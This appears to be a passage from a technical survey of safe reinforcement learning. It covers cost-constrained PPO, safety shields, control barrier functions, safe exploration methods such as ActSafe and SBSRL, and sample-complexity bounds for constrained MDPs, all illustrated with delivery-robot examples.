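On the block task, primal-dual PPO earned 37.9 less than unconstrained PPO. The limit may account for only part of that gap, because training may not have found the best policy within the limit. For example, the delivery robot's optimal value falls from 100 to 70 under a limit of 0.5, so the limit itself reduces the value by 30. If training produced a robot that stayed within the limit but achieved a value of only 62, the observed drop would be 38, and better training could recover only 8 of it.

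Tomilin and colleagues' results show that the shortfall can be large. On the task of stepping between hazards, unconstrained PPO achieved a reward of 8,262 with an average cost of only 15, which was within the limit. The PID version therefore fell at least 3,629 short of the reward it could have achieved. By the same reasoning, primal-dual PPO fell at least 2,437 short on the low-ceiling task.

PPO has a parameter that controls how far each update can move the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced it from 0.3 to 0.1 on the block task, primal-dual PPO's reward rose from 25.3 to 81.2, while its cost stayed close to 25. The new reward is higher than what unconstrained PPO earned with the original setting. Since a limit cannot raise the optimal value, unconstrained PPO must have been well below its own optimum. On the middle level of the goal task, FOCOPS earned 73.3 within the limit and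 unconstrained PPO earned 30.0, so using the difference to estimate how much reward the limit takes away would give a negative number.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects more systematically. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds for each. They plotted reward against cost for these policies to estimate the best reward available at each cost. The slope of the curve estimates how much reward is lost as the limit tightens, and an algorithm's distance below the curve estimates how far it falls short of the best available reward.

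The slope differed between tasks and between limits on the same task. Whether the usual multiplier rule or PID control did better depended on the limit, so a test at a single limit can favour one method by chance. Tomilin and colleagues also varied the limit and found that lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced primal-dual PPO's reward by much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased the reward. Theory predicts this pattern for the optimal value, whose slope never rises as the limit loosens.

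Spoor and colleagues' curve is still an estimate, because PPO produced every point on it. If PPO learns a task badly at every multiplier, the whole curve is too low and the measured shortfall is too small. Avoiding this error requires a problem with a known optimum. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses an emergency-braking problem that a convex solver can solve exactly. The paper's method stayed safe from every starting state tested and came within 1.05% of the optimum on average. The other constrained methods either fell further short of the optimum or failed to stay safe. Such a test measures the shortfall directly, but it is possible only for problems much simpler than controlling a walking robot.

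## Shields that block unsafe actions

Training under a cost limit controls the average cost, so individual episodes can still go far over the limit. A shield can rule out a bad outcome altogether, no matter how little the agent has learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) brought shielding from formal verification into reinforcement learning.

### How a classical shield works

Suppose a robot is driving towards a staircase. Its state is its distance from the edge in whole metres and its speed, from 0 to 3 metres per step. At each step it brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1. It then moves forward at the new speed. A state is bad if the robot has reached the edge.

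A classical shield has to exclude the states from which the robot can no longer be sure of stopping before the edge, not just block the moves that lead straight there. If the robot is 3 metres from the edge at speed 3, braking leaves it 1 metre away at speed 2, and it will reach the edge on the next step even if it brakes again.

1. The program starts with every state that is not bad.
2. It removes each state in which every action might lead to a bad or removed state. The first pass removes speed 2 at 1 metre, and speed 3 at 1 or 2 metres.
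3. It repeats this until a pass removes nothing. The second pass removes speed 3 at 3 metres, and the third removes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, the shield allows the actions whose possible next states all remain too.

When the robot is 5 metres from the edge and moving at speed 2, the shield blocks acceleration. Accelerating would leave the robot 2 metres from the edge, moving too fast to stop in time.

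The shield checks only one step at a time, yet it keeps the robot safe forever. Every remaining state has at least one allowed action, because otherwise the program would have removed it. Allowed actions lead only to remaining states, so a robot that starts in one can always continue and never leaves the set.

The shield also blocks no more than it has to. From a removed state, every policy has some chance of reaching a bad state, so a policy that takes a blocked action is not perfectly safe. The shield therefore never interferes with a perfectly safe policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls the two properties strong safety and strong permissiveness. A shield is more permissive if it leaves more of the safe policies unchanged.

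The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as which parcel the robot is carrying. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) recommend this in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* because a smaller model makes the shield easier to compute.

### Offering a list or overruling a choice

Engineers can connect a shield to an agent in two ways. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, so it works as an action mask. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely, then replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Besides the replacement rules described earlier, Pranger and Könighofer suggest substituting the least risky action.

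A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, while a pre-shield needs one that accepts masks. But a post-shield can distort what the agent learns, because the agent experiences the result of an action it did not choose.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method in which a second policy, trained to get out of danger, takes over when the main policy is likely to enter an unsafe state. This suits problems where danger is easy to recognise but good behaviour is hard to specify. But a learned recovery policy can fail, so it lacks the guarantee of a classical shield.

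### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks any action that might lead to a bad state, however unlikely that is. It would forbid the delivery robot's fast route even if the crash probability were one in a million. If every action in every state carried a little risk, the program would remove every state and produce no shield.

A threshold shield allows an action if the probability of then reaching a bad state is at most a chosen threshold. Engineers compute this probability for each action by assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible after taking it. If every action is too risky, Pranger and Könighofer's version allows only the least risky ones.

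The threshold limits the risk of each action but not necessarily the total risk. With a threshold of 0.25, the shield lets the delivery robot take the fast route on any morning, because one fast trip followed by slow ones has a crash probability of 0.2. The shield repeats this calculation every morning, each time on the assumption that the robot will take the slow route from the next day on. A robot that takes the fast route on ten mornings has an 89% chance of at least one crash. Heck and colleagues point out the same flaw in shields that limit how much an action may raise the minimum risk.

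Many threshold shields also calculate risk over only a fixed number of future steps. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a test in which the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. When the shield's calculation covered 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. When it covered 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

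### Why a shield cannot be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues prove that even a shield that tracks the total risk cannot have both properties of the classical shield.

Suppose a dispatcher sends a robot east or west with equal probability. On each side the robot can take a safe road or a shortcut that earns more but always ends in a crash. The owner accepts a crash probability of at most 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one side, whether east or west, crashes with probability 0.5 and is within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both sides always crashes.

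1. To leave the east-only policy unchanged, a shield must allow the shortcut when the robot is in the east.
2. To leave the west-only policy unchanged, it must allow the shortcut when the robot is in the west.
3. The shield receives the robot's path and choices so far, but not what the robot would have done on the other side. In the east, it therefore cannot distinguish the east-only policy from the one that takes both shortcuts. The same problem arises in the west.
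4. The policy that takes both shortcuts therefore passes through unchanged and always crashes.

So a shield that allows every safe policy also allows an unsafe one. Heck and colleagues construct a similar example for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. A limit of zero causes no conflict, because a risky action on one side breaks the limit whatever the robot would do on the other.

The proof assumes that the shield has no access to the whole policy. An engineer with access can calculate the total crash probability and reject only the policy that takes both shortcuts, but would have to repeat the calculation every time training changed the policy.

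### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield keeps full permissiveness and gives up some safety. It assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever its path did not lead, and it keeps a running total of the extra risk taken. Each step adds

(probability of the path so far) × (minimum risk after the choice − minimum risk before it)

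The total may not exceed the limit minus the minimum risk at the start. The shield blocks any choice that would take it higher.

The pessimistic shield instead assumes that the agent would have taken the riskiest actions elsewhere, so at first it allows only the safest actions. It adds up how much the agent's choices have reduced the maximum risk, again weighted by the probability of the path. Once this total reaches the amount by which the maximum risk at the start exceeded the limit, the shield allows any action.

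Suppose the delivery robot works for three mornings, tries to go fast each morning, and is allowed at most a 40% chance of crashing at all. Without a shield, the chance is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. Under the optimistic shield, the first fast morning adds 20% to the total and the second adds 0.8 × 20% = 16%. A third would raise the total to 48.8%, so the robot has to go slow that day. The pessimistic shield makes the robot go slow on the first morning, which lowers the maximum risk from 48.8% to 36%. That is below the limit, so the robot may go fast on the other two mornings. Both shields leave it with a 36% chance of a crash.

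The results differ when the robot might go east or west. The pessimistic shield blocks both shortcuts, but the optimistic shield allows them, since each adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the total on its own side. A robot that takes the shortcut on whichever side it goes therefore always crashes under the optimistic shield.

A saturated shield lies between these extremes. It is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. One saturated shield allows the eastern shortcut and blocks the western one, and another does the opposite. A third lets the robot take either shortcut with a probability of up to one half. Each allows some policies that the others block, so none is the most permissive, and the designer has to decide which safe policies to give up.

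Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly. Their program starts from a classical shield and approaches a saturated one gradually. It goes through a log of situations and choices, and permits each choice if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow is still within the limit. The resulting shield depends on the order of the log. If the eastern shortcut comes first, permitting it uses up all the allowed risk, and the western one stays blocked.

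The program can also collect the log while the agent works, as long as it changes the shield only between episodes. If it could approve choices during an episode, it would repeat the optimistic shield's mistake by approving the eastern shortcut for a robot in the east and the western one for a robot in the west.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four tasks, with three agents and three risk limits for each. The table shows the results for an agent that ignored safety, with a risk limit of 20%. The first number is the percentage chance of a bad outcome, and the second is the percentage of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

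| Task | No shield | Classical | Threshold | Built between episodes | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5 / – | 0 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 73.5 | 12.5 / 93.6 | 12.5 / 96.8 |
| Power management | 47.9 / – | 0 / 77.1 | 47.9 / 100 | 6.2 / 87.0 | 9.7 / 90.8 |
| Drone delivery, small | 24.0 / – | 0 / 20.7 | 24.0 / 100 | 16.0 / 53.8 | 20.0 / 65.6 |
| Drone delivery, large | 91.2 / – | 0 / 16.0 | 13.9 / 91.5 | 19.7 / 73.3 | 20.0 / 74.3 |

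The threshold shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit, and it never blocked anything in the power management task. The two gradually built shields always stayed within the limit and usually allowed far more than the classical shield. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the threshold shield.

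The corridor results illustrate the impossibility theorem. The agent was already within the limit without a shield, but the gradually built shields still blocked some of its choices. Memory also affected how many choices a shield allowed. In the small drone task, a version that considered only the current state, not the path to it, allowed 23.9% of choices, compared with 65.6% for the version built from a log.

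*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by le Court and colleagues (2025), describes another way to limit total risk, which adds information to the state, as Sauté does, and restricts the actions available in the enlarged model. If the designer knows the transition probabilities that affect safety, the agent is certain to stay within the limit during training and deployment.

### What shields do to learning and reward

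A shield cannot raise the optimal value when the environment is fixed and known, but it often helps an agent learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* reports experiments in which shielded agents always did at least as well as unshielded ones, and usually learned better. One reason is that a bad outcome often ends the episode. For example, an agent that keeps falling down the stairs seldom gets far enough to discover a reward on the other side of the room.

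The benefit of a shield can be large when rewards are rare and the agent cannot observe the full state. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) tested agents that had to cross mazes, manage fuel, and evade or intercept a robot. Their shield tracks every state the agent could be in and allows an action only if the agent can be sure of staying safe afterwards, whichever of those states it is in. They compared a single shield with a set of smaller ones that each cover part of the environment.

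| | Violations during training | Violations after training | Successful runs during training | Successful runs after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 | 25% | 40% |
| One shield | 0 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| Several smaller shields | 0 | 0 | 75% | 95% |

Pranger and Könighofer found a similar pattern in two grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to avoid slipping into lava. The shielded agent, with a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In the second, the agent had to avoid an opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to do this effectively, but the shielded agent did because its shield assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move.

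A shield lowers the final reward when the behaviour that earns the most reward is dangerous. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests this in an environment where the agent collects rewards close to a gravity well and may fall in. The program is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities, so it estimates a range for each one from the agent's experience. If an action's risk could be anywhere between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action. The study used cautious shields with a threshold of 5% and varied how many steps ahead the risk calculation went.

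| Shield | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Learned probabilities, 6 steps | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Learned probabilities, 50 steps | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Learned probabilities, 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Learned probabilities, 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% |
| True probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

Most of the unshielded agent's reward came from behaviour that the designer wanted to prevent, so the shield was meant to remove some of it. The loss caused by not knowing the probabilities is less desirable. At about the same level of risk, the agent with learned probabilities and 100 steps earned less than half as much reward as the agent with the true probabilities.

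Caution did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft-avoidance task, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, above the 5% threshold. The agent had found an imperfect route early on and had more data about it than about the alternatives. This made the route look safer, so the shield kept the agent on it. Ignoring uncertainty is the opposite error. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents often earn high rewards with shields based on a single best estimate of each probability, but these shields can be unsafe.

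The same shield may also help one learning algorithm and hinder another. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) trained 30 agents with each of two algorithms, DQN and SARSA, to drive a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. For both algorithms, the shield increased the number of runs without any unsafe step from 9 to 30. The number of agents that reached the top rose from 23 to 28 with DQN but fell from 23 to 20 with SARSA. Hashimoto and colleagues think SARSA did worse because the shield restricted the car near the edge of the safe region, where it sometimes has to go to gain momentum.

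### Control barrier functions

To compute their shield, Hashimoto and colleagues divided the car's position and speed into a grid of 6,000 points. Control engineers often avoid a grid by describing the safe region with a formula. They choose a function h(x) of the state x that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. The function is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, at least one available control satisfies

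dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that control, and α is a positive constant. If the system moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control, then dh/dt = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u). In 2014 Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada applied such functions to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead.

The inequality limits how fast h can fall. The limit tightens as the system gets closer to danger, and at the boundary, where h is zero, h cannot fall at all. If h starts at h₀, it is at least h₀ · e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative.

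Suppose a robot has to stay at least 1 metre from a staircase. Let x be its distance in metres and u its speed towards the stairs in metres per second, so that dx/dt = −u. With h(x) = x − 1, the inequality becomes −u ≥ −α(x − 1), or

u ≤ α(x − 1)

With α = 0.5, the robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second when it is 5 metres away, 1 metre per second at 3 metres, and not at all at 1 metre. If the policy outputs 3 metres per second at 5 metres, the filter reduces this to 2. It leaves speeds within the limit unchanged. In general, the filter uses the allowed control closest to the policy's output, which is the projection rule for continuous actions.

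This example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A real robot that brakes at b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v, so the designer can use h = x − 1 − v²/(2b) instead. At 4 metres per second with b = 2, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, so it must brake fully when it is 5 metres from the stairs. This is the continuous version of the classical shield's calculation, using a formula for the stopping distance instead of repeated passes through a list of states.

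The guarantee also assumes that the filter acts continuously. With α = 2, the robot may drive at 8 metres per second when it is 5 metres from the edge. If the filter updates only once a second, the robot will go over before the next update. For a system that updates in steps, a designer can instead require h at the next step to be at least (1 − α) times its present value, with α between 0 and 1.

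Finding a suitable h can be difficult when a system has many moving parts or several constraints. One constraint may require a robot to turn left while another requires it to turn right, which leaves no allowed control. Continuous shields can also leave an agent with no safe action. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to verify beforehand that a shield will have one in every state. The check also covers rules that depend on the past, such as a ban on driving in loops.

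### Model errors and the growth of computation

All these guarantees hold only if the model is accurate in the ways that matter for safety. The robot's shield allows a speed of 3 at 4 metres from the staircase because braking always works in the model. If the floor is wet and the brakes fail once, the robot moves to 1 metre at speed 3 and can no longer stop in time. The same can happen if the model is right but a sensor overstates the distance by a metre.

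Carr and colleagues explain that a classical shield needs a model of which transitions are possible, but not their exact probabilities. If the model includes transitions that never happen, the shield blocks more than necessary but remains safe. If the model leaves out one that does happen, the safety guarantee fails. A careful engineer would therefore include brake failure in the model, although the robot would then have to keep further from the stairs. In addition to the possible transitions, threshold shields and the shields for total risk need accurate probabilities or reliable bounds on them.

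Detailed models quickly become too large to use. A model with ten features that each take ten values has ten billion states. Pranger and Könighofer's software has to list every state, so they describe it as suitable only for small state spaces. Computation on small models can be fast. Heck and colleagues computed the minimum risks for their largest model, which had about 87,000 states, in less than a second. Their gradually built shields could then check at least 700 choices per second.

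Partial observation makes the problem much harder, because the program has to handle every set of states the agent might be in. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. In Carr and colleagues' maze task, computing one shield took about 10 minutes for 101 states and 105 minutes for 257. For 401 states, the computation did not finish within the limit of 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

Carr and colleagues divide the environment into regions, compute a shield for each, and allow an action only if every shield permits it. This took 27 minutes for the 401-state maze when it was divided into quadrants. They say the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than before, but the sizes they report show a smaller gain. The largest problem they solved with a single shield had 10,368 states, and the largest they solved by dividing the environment, among those with a reported total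 size, had 49,235. They chose the divisions by hand and leave automatic methods to future work.

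## Safe exploration

Safe exploration means respecting safety constraints while learning by trial. A shield can protect an agent from its first step onward because someone has already modelled the dangers. Without such a model, an agent usually has to try actions to find out which are dangerous.

### Why the learner needs prior knowledge

Suppose the delivery robot can take the slow route, worth 60 as before, or cross an old, untested bridge. If the bridge is sound, crossing it earns 10 every morning, for a value of 100. If the bridge is weak, it collapses on the first crossing, and the robot earns nothing from then on.

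1. Until the robot first tries the bridge, its observations are the same whether the bridge is sound or weak.
2. The probability p that it ever tries the bridge is therefore also the same in both cases.
3. If p is 0, the robot never falls, but it gives up 40 when the bridge is sound.
4. If p is above 0, the robot falls with probability p when the bridge is weak.

Only a robot with p = 1 is sure to find the best policy, and that robot will fall if the bridge is weak. A better learning algorithm cannot help, because the robot gets no evidence about the bridge until it steps onto it. An owner who thinks the bridge is 90% likely to be sound might still send the robot across at once, since the expected value is 90, but would have a 10% chance of losing it.

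*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which is harsher because it has no equivalent of the slow route. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Whichever action a learner tries first, in some possible environment that action leaves it with low reward forever.

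Most learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Some methods reset the agent after every episode, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. A third approach compares the agent's later choices only with the best ones still available to it. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then counts as a success, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. None of these approaches helps when a mistake is permanent, such as when a robot sinks to the bottom of a river.

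### What the learner can know in advance

If a designer already has a policy that is safe but not very good, such as a cautious hand-written controller, the agent can gather all its data with that policy. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) take this approach in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*. Their starting policy must choose somewhat at random so that the agent sees the results of different actions, and a second policy then learns from the data which of those actions work best. If the starting policy never enters an unsafe state, neither does the agent while it collects data. But a delivery robot that chooses at random among three safe streets can learn only which of them is fastest, and learns nothing about a bridge it never crosses. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that restricting exploration this way may limit performance.

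The agent needs a reason to think that a new action is safe before trying it, and smoothness can provide one. Suppose a robot is carrying glassware that breaks if vibration exceeds 10 units. At 1 km/h the vibration is 4, and the owner knows that it changes by at most 2 units for each 1 km/h change in speed. Vibration at 4 km/h therefore cannot exceed 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, so the robot can safely try that speed. If it then measures a vibration of 7, it has 3 units to spare and can go 1.5 km/h faster.

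If vibration actually rises by 1 unit per km/h, the robot's next speeds are 5.5 and 6.25 km/h. Each step covers half the remaining distance to 7 km/h, where the vibration reaches 10. If the owner had assumed a maximum change of 4 units per km/h, the robot would still be safe, but each step would cover only a quarter of the remaining distance. Assuming a maximum of 0.5 would let the robot go straight to 13 km/h and break the glass.

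An agent can get trapped while exploring. In 2012, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed a safety rule that lets an agent explore only if, given its beliefs about the environment, it will probably be able to return to where it started. For example, a Mars rover would stay out of a crater whose sides might be too steep to climb. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that finding the best exploration plan under this rule is NP-hard, so their algorithm searches a smaller set of plans that are certain to satisfy it.

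The agent has to consider each possible environment separately. Suppose the rover assigns a 50% probability to always being able to climb the slope and 50% to never being able to. If it averaged these into one model, each attempt would have a 50% chance of success, and the model would predict a 99.9% chance of getting out within ten attempts. There is actually a 50% chance that the rover is stuck forever.

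A designer can apply the rule without listing every possible harm. However, the rule permits any damage that doesn't trap the agent, such as a broken window, and it blocks worthwhile moves that the agent can't reverse.

### Expanding a set of safe policies

The glassware robot adjusts a single number and can measure vibration directly. A robot learning to drive has to choose a whole policy, and the cost of a policy depends on how the car responds to the controls, which the robot does not fully know. The ActSafe algorithm, from As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, extends the idea to this case. It learns a model of the environment that includes the uncertainty of each prediction, and it starts with at least one policy that meets the cost limit. In each episode, the program does the following:

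1. It calculates the highest expected cost of each policy in the safe set under any model that fits the data so far.
2. It adds a new policy if some policy already in the set is similar enough. The old policy's worst-case cost, plus the most by which the two policies' costs could differ, must be within the limit.
3. From the safe set, it runs the policy that should lead through the situations where the model is most uncertain.
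4. It updates the model with the new data.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, and the data so far put the expected cost of a trusted policy between 5 and 22. The expected cost of a similar new policy could be up to 6 higher, which makes it as high as 28, so the program leaves the new policy out. After a few more episodes, the range for the trusted policy narrows to between 8 and 15. The new policy's expected cost is now at most 21, so the program adds it. The agent has never run the new policy, but can now use it because it has learned more about the policies it already had.

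ActSafe first collects data to expand its set of safe policies. This phase is necessary because an agent that pursued only reward might never collect that data. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to the policy in the set with the highest reward.

Under smoothness assumptions about the environment, As and colleagues prove that with high probability every policy the agent runs, including the first, keeps its expected cost within the limit. They also prove that the agent ends up with nearly the highest reward it can reach by expanding the set. The number of episodes needed for this guarantee grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

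In tests on two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety penalties. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty did incur penalties, as did an exploration method with no safety constraint, but both earned more reward than ActSafe afterwards.

For harder tasks, in which a simulated robot navigates by camera, the researchers replaced the statistical model with neural networks. An untrained network cannot predict which policies are safe, so they let the agents collect data for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, before enforcing the safety limit. ActSafe then violated the limit much less than three other methods, including CPO, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. A company training a physical robot would have to collect this initial data in a simulator or under close supervision, or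 pay for the crashes.

Vignola and colleagues published a successor, SBSRL, in May 2026. They note that finding the worst case among all plausible models is usually intractable, so practical versions of methods like ActSafe use approximations that lose the safety guarantee. SBSRL instead draws a finite number of models at random and requires the policy to meet a slightly tighter limit in each one. If at least one model is close enough to the real environment, the policy is safe in the real environment too.

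The number of models needed depends on how likely a random model is to be close. If the probability is 1%, the program needs 299 models for a 95% chance that at least one is close. But the guarantee requires a single model to be close in every coordinate of the state. If the chance is 1% for each of four coordinates, the probability of being close in all four is one in a hundred million, and the program needs about 300 million models. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

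To explore, SBSRL picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among the safe policies expected to reveal enough new information. It stops learning when no safe policy is expected to do so. On the pendulum task, it found an optimal policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that spent the first three or five episodes purely on exploration.

The researchers also tested a neural-network version on a small remote-controlled race car, which it had to drive round a stack of tyres, choosing the controls 60 times a second. They first trained it on recorded drives with the real car. Across three runs, it improved on its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A version that checked only the average of its cost predictions lost more energy in collisions.

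### Why the best policy may stay out of reach

On a corrugated road, a vehicle may shake less at high speed than at moderate speed. Suppose the glassware robot's best speed is 12 km/h, where its vibration is 5, but its vibration is above 10 between 7 and 9 km/h. A robot that starts at 1 km/h can never reach 12 km/h safely, because it can certify a new speed only from a nearby one. More data won't help, because the speeds between 7 and 9 km/h really are unsafe.

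The guarantees for ActSafe and SBSRL therefore compare the final policy only with policies that the agent can reach. For SBSRL, a policy is reachable if the agent could change it gradually into one of the initial safe policies while staying within the limit by some margin throughout. The size of this margin affects which policies are reachable. If vibration peaked at 9.8 instead of going over 10, a robot with perfect measurements could move gradually past the peak. A robot that kept 0.5 units in reserve would treat 9.5 as its limit and stop before reaching the peak.

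A designer can get around such a gap by supplying a second starting policy on the other side, perhaps from a simulator or a human driver. The designer can also let the agent try a policy that might be unsafe and interrupt it in time. In 2021 Dominik Baumann and colleagues proposed GoSafe, which learns which states a backup controller can recover from and switches to that controller to end a risky trial early. This works when danger builds up gradually, but it would not have helped the robot on the bridge.

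### The price in samples

Safety also affects how much data a learner needs. Theorists usually measure this for a problem with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where each step's reward and cost are between 0 and 1. The learner must find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of that of the best policy that meets the cost limit.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, consider two versions of this task. In the first, called relaxed feasibility, the final policy may exceed the cost limit by up to ε. Their algorithm then needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, which is also the minimum for learning without any cost limit. In the second, called strict feasibility, the final policy may not exceed the limit at all, and the number rises to about

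SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²)

where ζ is the safety margin, or the amount by which the safest policy stays inside the limit. Both expressions leave out constants and logarithms.

With 20 states, 5 actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.5, the first expression gives 400,000 episodes. With a safety margin ζ of 1, the second gives 40 million, or 100 times as many. The ratio is (H/ζ)², so it falls to 4 if the margin is 5 and rises to 10,000 if the margin is 0.1.

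A rough derivation shows where this factor comes from.

1. The learner's estimates contain errors. To be confident of meeting a limit d, it has to aim for a lower limit, d − Δ, where Δ allows for the error.
2. One policy that meets the lower limit is a mixture. It follows the best policy with probability 1 − Δ/ζ and the safest policy with probability Δ/ζ. The safest policy costs d − ζ, so the mixture costs at most d − Δ.
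3. The total reward of an episode is between 0 and H, so the mixture earns at most H · Δ/ζ less than the best policy.
4. To keep this loss below ε, the learner needs Δ to be at most εζ/H.
5. It therefore has to estimate costs to within εζ/H, which is H/ζ times as precise as ε. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so this takes (H/ζ)² times as much.

In the example, the learner has to estimate costs to within 0.05 instead of 0.5.

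Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, prove that needing some extra samples is unavoidable. Their learner has a simulator that samples the next state for any state and action it chooses. Under strict feasibility, every algorithm needs at least about SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples in the worst case. In a discounted problem, 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to the episode length, so this expression has the same form as the one for episodes. The match is not exact, because Vaswani and colleagues count single transitions and Liu and colleagues count whole episodes.

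The safety margin has the same effect when the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) find that strict feasibility multiplies the required number of samples by 1/ζ², where ζ is the margin, and prove lower bounds with the same factor. The margin is measured per step, so it is at most 1, and a margin of 0.1 multiplies the number of samples by 100.

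Having several cost limits may further increase the number of samples needed. For the algorithm in Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, the bound on samples grows in proportion to the number of limits under relaxed feasibility and to its cube under strict feasibility. Three limits instead of one would multiply these bounds by 3 and 27, respectively. This growth may come from the method rather than the problem, since Buckley and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm for relaxed feasibility whose bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of limits, although it grows with the square of the number of states.

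Strict feasibility applies only to the final policy, not to the policies used in training. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues deliberately underestimates the cost of actions it has rarely tried, which encourages it to try them, so its early policies can exceed the limit. The total violation during training is bounded, but an episode 2 units below the limit cancels out one 2 units above it. Exceeding the limit during training harms nobody if the training takes place in a simulator, as in the work of Vaswani and colleagues.

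### Asking for help

All these methods limit expected damage, which is suitable when the owner can repair it. But a surgical robot that kills a patient cannot make up for it by operating well afterwards. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study agents that risk such permanent harm and can ask a mentor what to do, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

In their model, the agent sees an input in each of T rounds, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities for the actions taken is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all the rounds. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus its own.

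The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of the chances in each round, which makes the task much harder than ordinary learning, where only the average error has to shrink. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 in every round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. The total risk has to approach zero, not just the risk per round. The agent also never observes these probabilities, and by the time it noticed a catastrophe, it would be too late to learn from it.

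The agent can generalise from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor recommends an action for one input, taking that action on a similar input is nearly as safe as taking the one the mentor would choose there. The extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two inputs, where L is a constant. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually be safe to follow for a 3.1 mm spot.

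They prove that even with this assumption, an agent has to keep asking the mentor. If the share of rounds in which it asks falls to zero as T grows, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor never would.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the safe action varies at random from section to section. The agent therefore learns nothing about one section by asking in another, and it can only guess in sections where it has never asked.

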